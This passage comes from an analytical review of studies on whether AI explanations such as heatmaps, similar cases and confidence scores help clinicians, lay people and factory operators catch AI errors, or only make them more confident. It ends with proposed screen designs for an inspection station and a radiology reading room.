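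The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential users were the least accurate to begin with. Among lay people, deferential participants scored 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers defined the groups.

### Seeing the AI's advice before or after deciding

The other half of the participants saw the AI's output before answering, then reconsidered with it hidden. If people anchor on the first answer they see, this order should make them defer to the AI more.

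Answering alone before seeing the AI made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered alone first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who did so were 2.0 points less accurate. Neither difference is significant.

The evidence on deference is only suggestive. When the AI came first, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read the language-model text. Columbia DBMI describes the physicians' difference as a weak point in their resistance, but after adjustment for age, experience and other factors, it shrinks to 12 points and could easily be chance (P = 0.15). The differences among lay people aren't significant either. Each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions, which is very little to judge deference by.

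### A model trained to be fair across skin tones

Participants were less accurate on dark skin, a familiar problem in dermatology. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers with a method that discourages a network from relying on features that reveal skin tone. In testing, the mole classifier's balanced accuracy was 2.1 points higher on light skin than on dark skin, compared with 9.1 points higher with ordinary training.

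With the AI's help, the gap in lay people's accuracy fell from 3.3 points to 1.7, and the gap in physicians' first diagnoses fell from 4.6 to 2.9. Neither reduction is statistically significant. No participant used a model without fairness training, so the reductions can't be attributed to that training.

The AI's overall accuracy may also matter. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI that was 84% accurate narrowed the gap among primary care physicians, while one that was 47% accurate widened it.

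### Annotated X-rays for radiologists and other doctors

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. The 222 participants saw a short case description, an X-ray and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had a mark where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers attributed the advice either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist.

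Marks raised accuracy by 5.66% among the internal and emergency doctors (P = 0.042) and by 3.41% among the radiologists (P = 0.120). The analysis covered six cases, so the larger gain is about one extra correct diagnosis for every three doctors.

This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than the paper's title implies. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but they are just 2.25 points apart. Judging from the published P values, the true difference could range from about five points in the radiologists' favour to nine in the other doctors' favour. On the hardest case, marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The radiologists may have gained less overall mainly because they found the other cases easy.

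All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the design can't detect over-reliance. A doctor who accepted every suggestion without looking at the film would get the same perfect score as one who studied every mark carefully. The experiment would need to include wrong advice to distinguish them. Wrong advice might most reduce the accuracy of the less specialised doctors, who benefited most from the correct advice here.

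### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied how individuals differed. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images unaided, then 65 with a model's estimate, then 65 with the estimate and a prototype explanation, which matched parts of the scan to parts of earlier scans. Clinicians normally work out the age from measurements, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar even to these specialists.

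Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 with explanations as well. The last drop wasn't statistically significant, and the explanations always came last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed every time in both stages. Some clinicians became less accurate when they saw explanations. Those who later said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. With ten people, though, only a very strong link would have been detectable.

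Nicolson and colleagues defined good and bad reliance by whether the model's or the clinician's estimate was closer to the truth, because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relies on the model when its estimate is closer, or doesn't when it is further away. Failing to rely on a closer estimate is under-reliance, and relying on a worse one is over-reliance.

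Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the sonographer's estimate is 220 days and the model's estimate is 205. Moving to 205 would be appropriate, although it is also wrong, and staying at 220 would be under-reliance. If the sonographer's estimate had been 202 and the model's 215, moving to 215 would be over-reliance.

They also measured how far people moved, using the weight of advice:

W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

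A sonographer who changes an estimate from 220 to 210 when the model's estimate is 205 has moved 10 of the 15 points towards the model, a weight of 0.67. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. With explanations, under-reliance was still about twice as common as over-reliance.

This measure scores the decision separately from its result, which is useful when a clinician moves in the right direction but overshoots. But a high score doesn't prove good judgment. Someone who copied the model every time would score well because the model was usually closer, and their average error would have been 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 for the group.

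### Skill, difficulty or the AI's lead over the user

The table compares these results with those of the neurosurgeons described earlier, who graded brain tumours with and without heatmaps.

| Users and task | Users alone | AI alone | Gain from plain AI | Further change with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, brain tumours | 82.5% | 88% | +5.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Lay people, moles | 69.7% | 83.3% | +4.8 points | +0.7 to +2.9 points |
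| Primary care physicians, skin diseases | 11.5% | 79.2% | +25.8 points | −8.1 to −4.2 points |
| Ultrasound clinicians, fetal age | 23.5 days' error | 9.4 days' error | 7.8 days less | 1.4 days less |

How far the AI outperformed users largely explains how much they gained from seeing its predictions without explanations. The primary care physicians were furthest behind the AI and gained the most, and the ultrasound clinicians, whose errors were more than twice the model's, also gained a lot. But explanations were not more useful to users who were far behind the AI. The physicians did no better with them, and the ultrasound clinicians did only slightly better.

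Skill doesn't reliably predict how much a person benefits from explanations. Dermatologists and neurosurgeons are both specialists, but neurosurgeons gained almost nothing, while dermatologists gained 2.8 points in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. It seems to matter more whether users can verify the marked evidence. They can verify that a socket is empty, for example, but not a tumour's grade.

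Doctors' skill may still make them less likely than lay people to be misled by a fluent but wrong explanation, and the medical students' results point the same way. However, the lay people chose between two answers and started at 70% accuracy, while the physicians had hundreds of possible answers and started below 12%. That difference could account for most of the apparent resistance. The experiment does not show whether the same physicians would have done better than lay people on the moles.

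Xu and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the user's expertise, with more caution for the public and more detail for clinicians who disagree with the AI. Job title may be too crude a guide for this, since nine people with the same job responded very differently to the same explanations in Nicolson and colleagues' study.

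## Whether users become more accurate or only more confident

A highlighted scan can make doctors more confident in a diagnosis without making them right more often. The persuasion view predicts that this will be common. If doctors use the evidence to check the AI, their confidence should rise mainly when they are right. Many studies of explanations measure how confident people say they feel or how much they say they trust the AI, but these measures don't show whether people make more correct decisions.

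### How researchers measure confidence, trust and usefulness

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define confidence as a user's belief that a decision is correct, trust as the belief that the system is competent, and usefulness as whether an explanation helps the user achieve a goal. Confidence and trust can move in opposite directions. A radiologist who overrules the AI without hesitation has high confidence and low trust.

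Researchers usually measure all three by asking people for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. They measure performance by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers, but only 23 of the 82 healthcare studies in the review did this. Ratings can be misleading. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often understood AI outputs less well than they thought.

### A worked example of calibration

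Confidence matters because a doctor who feels unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the doctor is right, and it is most helpful if it is clearly lower when the doctor is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with an AI that shows no heatmaps and gets 80 right. Adding heatmaps leaves accuracy at 80% but changes the radiologist's average confidence in one of three ways. The table includes the over–under index (average confidence minus accuracy), which *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* uses to measure calibration. A positive value means overconfidence.

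| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Over–under index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 80% | 60% | 76% | −0.04 |
| Heatmap, equal rise | 90% | 70% | 86% | +0.06 |
| Heatmap, rise only when right | 95% | 60% | 88% | +0.08 |
| Heatmap, larger rise when wrong | 85% | 85% | 85% | +0.05 |

The hospital sends a scan to a second reader whenever the first reader is less than 70% sure. If every answer has the average confidence shown in the table, the second reader sees all 20 mistakes with plain AI, but none after confidence rises equally for correct and wrong answers. The hospital could catch those mistakes by raising its threshold to 80%, but it would need to know that confidence had risen. In the last row, no threshold separates the mistakes from the correct answers.

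A rise in confidence is therefore harmless only if it is larger on correct answers than on wrong ones. Even then, a small rise on wrong answers could push some of them over the threshold. The over–under index doesn't show this because it uses only averages. It is furthest from zero in the third row, where confidence best separates correct answers from wrong ones. Studies should also report confidence separately for correct and wrong answers.

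Users can be as confident when AI advice is wrong as when it is right. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a test of workplace decisions, participants' average confidence was about 63% both when the AI was right and when it was wrong but sounded sure. Their accuracy was 53% with the right advice and 40% with that wrong advice. The test didn't examine explanations.

### Fifty-one studies of medical imaging

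Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI outputs for medical images. For each outcome, they counted how many results went in each direction among the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
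| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A positive result for trust means only that clinicians' trust or confidence rose. If it rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones, the explanation may have done harm. The 24 positive results are therefore equally compatible with the persuasion view and the checking view.

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the evidence that explanations help. The review included studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI, and a comparison with no AI can be positive even if the explanation contributes nothing. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeons' improvement as positive, although nearly all of it came from the prediction alone. Ud Din and colleagues point this out when they discuss that study, but they don't separate the two kinds of comparison in their count.

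The tally also gives every study the same weight, whatever its size. The median study had ten clinicians, and two of the studies that reported better diagnoses had four and nine. Ud Din and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in eight. They automatically rated studies with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the ratings partly reflect size. The ratings add up to 52 studies, not 51, as do the counts of study designs, so they may have counted one study twice, but one study doesn't change the overall pattern.

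Judging by the review's descriptions, only three of the eight low-risk studies compared clinicians' accuracy when using AI with and without explanations. These are the studies of neurosurgeons, geneticists and breast images described earlier. None found that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

The safety row covers studies of whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions uncritically. Only two of the six results are positive, but the two negative results are weak evidence that explanations fail to do so. The Italian study's 86% agreement rate includes agreement with correct predictions, and in the breast study, showing the tumour's location hardly changed agreement with the AI. The mixed result bears most directly on calibration, since explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions, though that study had only six clinicians.

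### Puzzles in which confidence rose and accuracy did not

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence and accuracy step by step as 27 master's students completed abstract visual patterns. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a text by a language model or a heatmap.

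| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With prediction and explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's prediction raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 points without making them more confident. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy any further. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

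Critics of explanations would expect this, but the explanation always came last, so people may have become more confident just from considering the same puzzle a third time. A comparison group that saw the prediction twice, without an explanation, would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from repetition.

The experiment also suggests that confidence affects how people respond to advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% at the highest. Confidence helps when the AI is wrong, but it also leads people to reject correct advice.

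In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles with advice from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Different groups saw different kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, students still answered correctly in 16.2% of cases with explanations and 37.5% with the AI's stated probabilities. The difference across conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The paper's August 2026 revision is more cautious than the April version and describes the advantage of probabilities only as a pattern in this sample. Students were not significantly more accurate with any kind of added support than with the prediction alone.

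The results were different when 80 students solved verbal logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A language model's explanations led to the highest accuracy and the most recovery from errors, ahead of probabilities and explanations by human experts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons are easier to apply to a written argument than to a picture. The probabilities were also less informative, because the model often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. But the experiments used different models and explanations as well as different tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered.

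### Radiographers who trusted the AI less and diagnosed better

Trust can fall while accuracy rises. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 students. Each participant was given three of 21 examinations of arms and hands and had to decide whether anything was wrong. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21.

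Participants judged each image first without a heatmap, then with one. After seeing all the images from an examination, they received the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The table shows their accuracy at each stage.

| | Unaided | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
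| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Across all participants and examinations, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6%. Trust in the AI, rated from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Less trust was reasonable, since the AI was right 57% of the time. Nobody told the participants the correct answers, so they may have noticed for themselves that some of the AI's output was poor. Of the 94 participants, 16 gave no final rating, and their ratings might have changed the averages.

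Despite their lower trust, participants' accuracy still fell by about five points when the AI was wrong. Students were more easily swayed than radiographers. They said that the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5% of responses and the AI's diagnosis in 32.7%, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% among radiographers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and last stages by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among radiographers.

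On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. This doesn't show that heatmaps are worse than AI without them, because participants saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis and so couldn't use it to check a diagnosis. They also judged single images with the heatmap but whole examinations with the diagnosis. Since a fracture may be visible from only one angle, some of the later gain could come from having seen every image. Conditions were also poor, with 40 of the 94 participants using a mobile phone.

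### When confidence follows accuracy or stays the same

In other studies, confidence and accuracy improved together. Annotated advice raised both in the head CT trial by Gaube and colleagues. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI model each made decisions with and without the other's support. With support, the gap in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers grew from about 16 to 33 percentage points, so confidence better predicted whether an answer was correct. But these averages include the model's answers as well as the radiologists', and compare support with no support, so they don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

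In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score, then saw an explanation of that uncertainty. The explanation made them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the AI had marked as uncertain. Results were mixed when the AI was wrong but reported low uncertainty. Some experts became more confident because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. With five people and nine questions, the study is only weak evidence that such explanations can improve calibration. They seemed least dependable on the errors that an uncertainty score also misses.

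In two other studies, explanations had no clear effect on confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none in an experiment with about 200 people. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. In the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues, which had 16 participants, hospital staff welcomed the explanations, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. Neither their confidence nor the amount of advice they accepted changed significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a small effect.

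AI advice may also raise confidence without an explanation. When radiology residents reread mammograms with AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so the second look may account for some of these changes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to be more confident with an AI tool than without it (p = .058). Their confidence wasn't related to whether the tool was right, although their accuracy was 62.5% when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

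### What the CLIX-M checklist asks evaluators to report

In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) propose 14 items for studies of explanations in clinical software. The first is the explanation's purpose, and three others cover whether the explanation is relevant to the task, agrees with clinical reasoning and helps a clinician decide what to do. Clinicians rate each of these three on a four-point scale, preferably with several experts taking part. Brankovic and colleagues advise against combining the ratings into one score, because an explanation can be relevant without helping a clinician decide what to do.

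Five items concern the explanation's technical quality, including how often it is correct and whether it stays consistent when the model or method changes slightly. The other five include bias, limitations and a comparison of the factors behind the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

One item, called "confidence", refers to the certainty of the explanation, not of the user. Developers can measure it by repeatedly sampling the data, recomputing the explanation and checking how much the ranking of the most important factors varies. A doctor who sees a stable ranking may still be too confident or not confident enough.

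No item in Brankovic and colleagues' checklist covers the accuracy of users' decisions with and without the explanation, or their confidence when they are right and when they are wrong. A heatmap could therefore score well on relevance, correctness and consistency even if it made doctors more confident in their mistakes. The checklist is provisional, and Brankovic and colleagues plan to revise it with a wider group of experts.

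## Which ways of showing evidence help users catch errors

People can miss an AI's error because they accept its answer before forming their own, because the screen shows only evidence for that answer, or because they don't know which cases the AI handles badly. The mark used to show the evidence may also be too vague to check, or so routine that people stop looking at it. Each explanation suggests a different change to the screen, and researchers have tested some of these changes.

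### Deciding before seeing the AI

If people anchor on the AI's answer, it should help to make them answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with an AI that simply showed its suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

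When people judge medical images, answering before they see the AI's answer doesn't prevent over-reliance on it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged 15 images for skin cancer, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of them. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but it fell on each of the three images the AI got wrong. Because all the participants answered first, the figures don't show whether they would have followed the AI even more without that step. In the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was almost the same whether people gave their own answer first or saw the AI's first.

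Kunar's mammogram experiments had more encouraging results, with people missing fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the marks. Perhaps looking first helps when people would otherwise stop searching once they saw a mark. A photograph of a single mole leaves little to search, so answering first can only help users keep their own judgment, which they seem willing to give up.

### Showing evidence for and against

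A Grad-CAM heatmap leaves out evidence against the AI's answer, so it doesn't help a doctor who wants to challenge that answer. Some designs show evidence both for and against it. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only two of six studies found that explanations made clinicians safer users of AI, and both used such designs. Both studies came from Federico Cabitza's group in Milan and involved spinal fractures.

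In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to judge 18 X-rays. After each answer, the software showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that didn't. The doctor then gave a final answer. The software never gave an answer of its own. Cabitza and colleagues call this "frictional AI", meaning AI designed to make people think harder. They also use the term for forced waits and slowed-down software, but their experiment imposed no delay.

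The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues call this gain significant, but Cabitza and colleagues report a P value of 0.53. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and five for the worse. If the changes were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six residents did, although the residents rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

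When the doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. The two-to-one mix of examples may have contributed, because it supported the doctor's first answer whether or not that answer was right. The examples could also mislead. For one fracture that is hard to see on an X-ray, the closest matches were healthy spines.

The other experiment, in *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), used heatmaps. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists judged 18 difficult X-rays alone, then saw one heatmap supporting a fracture and another supporting its absence before making a final decision. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (P = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because two competing heatmaps were too much to take in. The positive result comes from a subgroup of a small sample and only just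 passes the usual significance threshold. The experiment also compared doctors' final answers with their own first answers, so some of the gain could come from looking twice.

Neither experiment shows that people catch more of an AI's errors, because the AI gave no answer for them to reject. These designs prevent over-reliance on the AI's answer by withholding it, so people also lose the benefit of correct answers. In the brain tumour experiment described earlier, neurosurgeons gained 5.2 points from the AI's answer alone. A hospital with an accurate AI could therefore lose more than it gains by withholding the AI's answers.

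Even if showing both sides doesn't help people catch errors now, it may improve their own decision-making skills. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without the AI more than one-sided explanations did, and didn't make their decisions less accurate. A hospital that worries about doctors losing their skills might value this.

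### Showing how reliable the AI is on similar cases

A user who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the case on the screen. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more specific information helps. The 272 participants, American adults recruited online with an average age of 37, used census data to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year.

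One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's prediction, which was wrong on eight of the 40 people:

- One group saw only the prediction.
- Another also learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate.
- Another saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.
- Another saw how accurate the AI was on similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to identify where the AI tended to make errors. The tree sorted people into groups. For each person, the screen showed the share of their group that the AI had classified correctly.

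*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly reports results from this experiment, since the number of participants is the same and all four of the earlier researchers worked on it. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues had earlier reported that any information about the AI's performance helped, which makes the finding about overall accuracy less secure.

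The benefit on confident errors is also puzzling. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was overconfident on half of its errors, and matched the displays so that whenever the AI's confidence was high, its stated accuracy on similar people was above 80%. On those errors, the figure for similar people was misleadingly high too, so people can't have used it to spot the mistake. The benefit may have arisen because this figure was less extreme than the confidence score, or because the reminder that the AI was 80% accurate overall kept people cautious.

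Gurney and colleagues present the results as guidance for doctors, but the participants weren't chosen for medical knowledge. Participants also learned the correct answer after every decision, which would have helped them judge how useful the figures were. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the patient's outcome.

An AI's stated probability for each answer is easier to provide, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In the pattern puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw these probabilities were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction.

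### Changing the heatmap itself

If a heatmap covers too large an area, a doctor can't tell what to check. Grad-CAM normally uses the last set of feature maps in the network, which produces broad patches. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) compared these broad heatmaps with finer ones from the layer before. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures on 18 X-rays shown with the AI's verdict and a heatmap.

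Accuracy was 4.1 points higher overall with the finer heatmaps than with the broad ones. It was 13.4 points higher when the AI reported a fracture and 5.9 points lower when the AI reported none, although the 5.9-point drop wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. In one rare type of fracture, the finer heatmap marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the broad one mainly marked a part of the bone that this fracture doesn't involve.

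Doctors who saw the whole heatmap coloured red for a fracture or blue for no fracture were 4.9 points less accurate than those who saw the usual scale from blue to red. A doctor in an earlier study had suggested the single colour to make the verdict obvious at a glance. Famiglini and colleagues think the usual scale worked better because doctors were familiar with it. However, the doctors who saw the usual scale also read the AI's verdict in words, while the others had to infer it from the colour, so the written verdict could also explain the difference.

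The result for finer heatmaps is weaker than a P value of 0.044 would normally indicate. The doctors saw finer heatmaps on nine X-rays and broad ones on a different nine. A gain of 4.1 points is about a third of an X-ray per doctor, so one unusually hard image could have produced it. Famiglini and colleagues also resampled the 16 doctors' scores to create larger samples, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Their 95% interval for the gain is 4.5 to 5.9 points, which excludes the observed 4.1.

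Everyone in the experiment saw a heatmap, and the published comparisons don't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The results are a reason to test several versions of a heatmap before installing one, but they don't show that any version helps doctors catch errors.

### Showing more when the AI is less sure

A worker who sees an overlay on every product may stop paying attention to it. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes an interface that shows more evidence when the AI is unsure or a mistake would be serious. The paper bases this design on two systems installed in food factories.

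One system checks the size and weight of frozen seafood portions. When a tray arrives, the system photographs it, weighs it and shows the operator whether it passes. The operator can open a second layer with outlines and measurements, and the screen resets when the tray leaves. The other system monitors packages on a conveyor, each with an indicator that changes colour if oxygen gets in. The operator watches a continuous flow and steps in only when something is wrong.

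The proposed rule depends on the AI's confidence and the level of risk:

| AI's confidence | Ordinary risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Verdict and basic figures | Verdict and basic figures |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.90 | Faint overlay, with details on request | Full evidence |
| 0.60 or below | Full evidence | Full evidence |

Aharari reports that the conveyor system takes about 1.2 seconds on average to process an image, and he describes its accuracy as high. He doesn't report a trial of the new screens with operators. He offers the thresholds as starting points and recommends that future trials measure errors, response times, workload and trust.

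The top row of the table is a problem because it gives operators the least evidence about the AI's confident errors, even when the risk is high. Suppose an AI is confident about 900 of 1,000 products and wrong on 2% of them, and less confident about the other 100 and wrong on 15%. It makes 18 confident errors and 15 others, so more than half of its errors would appear without evidence unless the operator asked for it.

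Operators may not ask to see evidence that is shown only on request. Most of the neurosurgeons in the earlier experiment chose to see the heatmap on fewer than 30% of scans. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### A screen for one inspection station

Suppose an operator checks circuit boards that an AI has flagged as faulty. The screen shows the photograph, the AI's verdict, a coloured overlay and a picture of a faultless board, much like the display that worked at Siemens. The overlay appears on every flagged board, however confident the AI is. Workers at Siemens were no slower with the overlay, so hiding it would save little time.

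A line below the verdict reads, "The AI was right on 45 of the last 60 boards flagged at this connector." This design is based on the income experiment, which was very different from factory work. The line gives the number of boards because a percentage alone can hide how few boards it is based on. If the AI was right on four out of five boards, its true accuracy at that connector could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

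When the operator finds nothing wrong at the marked place, the screen removes the overlay, and the operator must search the whole board before passing it. This is meant to keep operators from ending their search early, as participants did in the chocolate experiments. A warning alone might not prevent that. But none of the studies described here tested a compulsory second search, and operators might learn to click through it.

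For every tenth board on the line, including boards that the AI passed, the operator decides before seeing any verdict or overlay. This applies Kunar's finding to a sample, because doing it for every board would take much longer. At five extra seconds per board, it would add about 83 minutes per 1,000 boards, compared with about eight minutes for every tenth board. The factory can also use the sample to measure how accurate its operators are without help, and the operators may find defects that the AI missed.

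In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) also suggest showing similar products when the AI is unsure, along with the labels that both the AI and human inspectors gave them. They developed the idea with companies in the car, aerospace and coatings industries but haven't tested it.

### A screen for one reading room

A radiologist looking for lung lesions can read the X-ray and record an answer before seeing the AI's. The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed, and doctors may dislike it, but it lets the hospital count how often radiologists abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

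The screen then shows the AI's verdict in words and marks the suspicious area. A heatmap uses the familiar colours and the finer layer, provided a trial on the hospital's own X-rays supports that choice. If the tool also writes a report, it gives step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis, because radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses often followed the first one when it was wrong.

If the radiologist and the AI agree, the reading ends. If they disagree, the screen adds two similar X-rays, one with a confirmed lesion and one without, and the AI's track record on similar X-rays at that hospital. Showing one of each avoids favouring the radiologist's first answer. The X-rays appear automatically because doctors may not request evidence when they need it. If the disagreement remains, a second radiologist reads the original X-ray, however confident the first radiologist is, because an explanation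 can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

This screen can't help when the radiologist and the AI both miss the same lesion, since nothing triggers a second look. Sending another reader a random sample of the films on which the two agreed would catch some of these cases, but it would take up that reader's time.

The studies described here tested parts of this design separately, often with lay people or small groups of doctors. None tested showing more evidence in response to disagreement, showing balanced pairs of similar films alongside an AI's verdict, or using the whole sequence together. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes a controlled experiment on how features of a clinical interface affect doctors' checking and diagnostic accuracy, but has no results yet.
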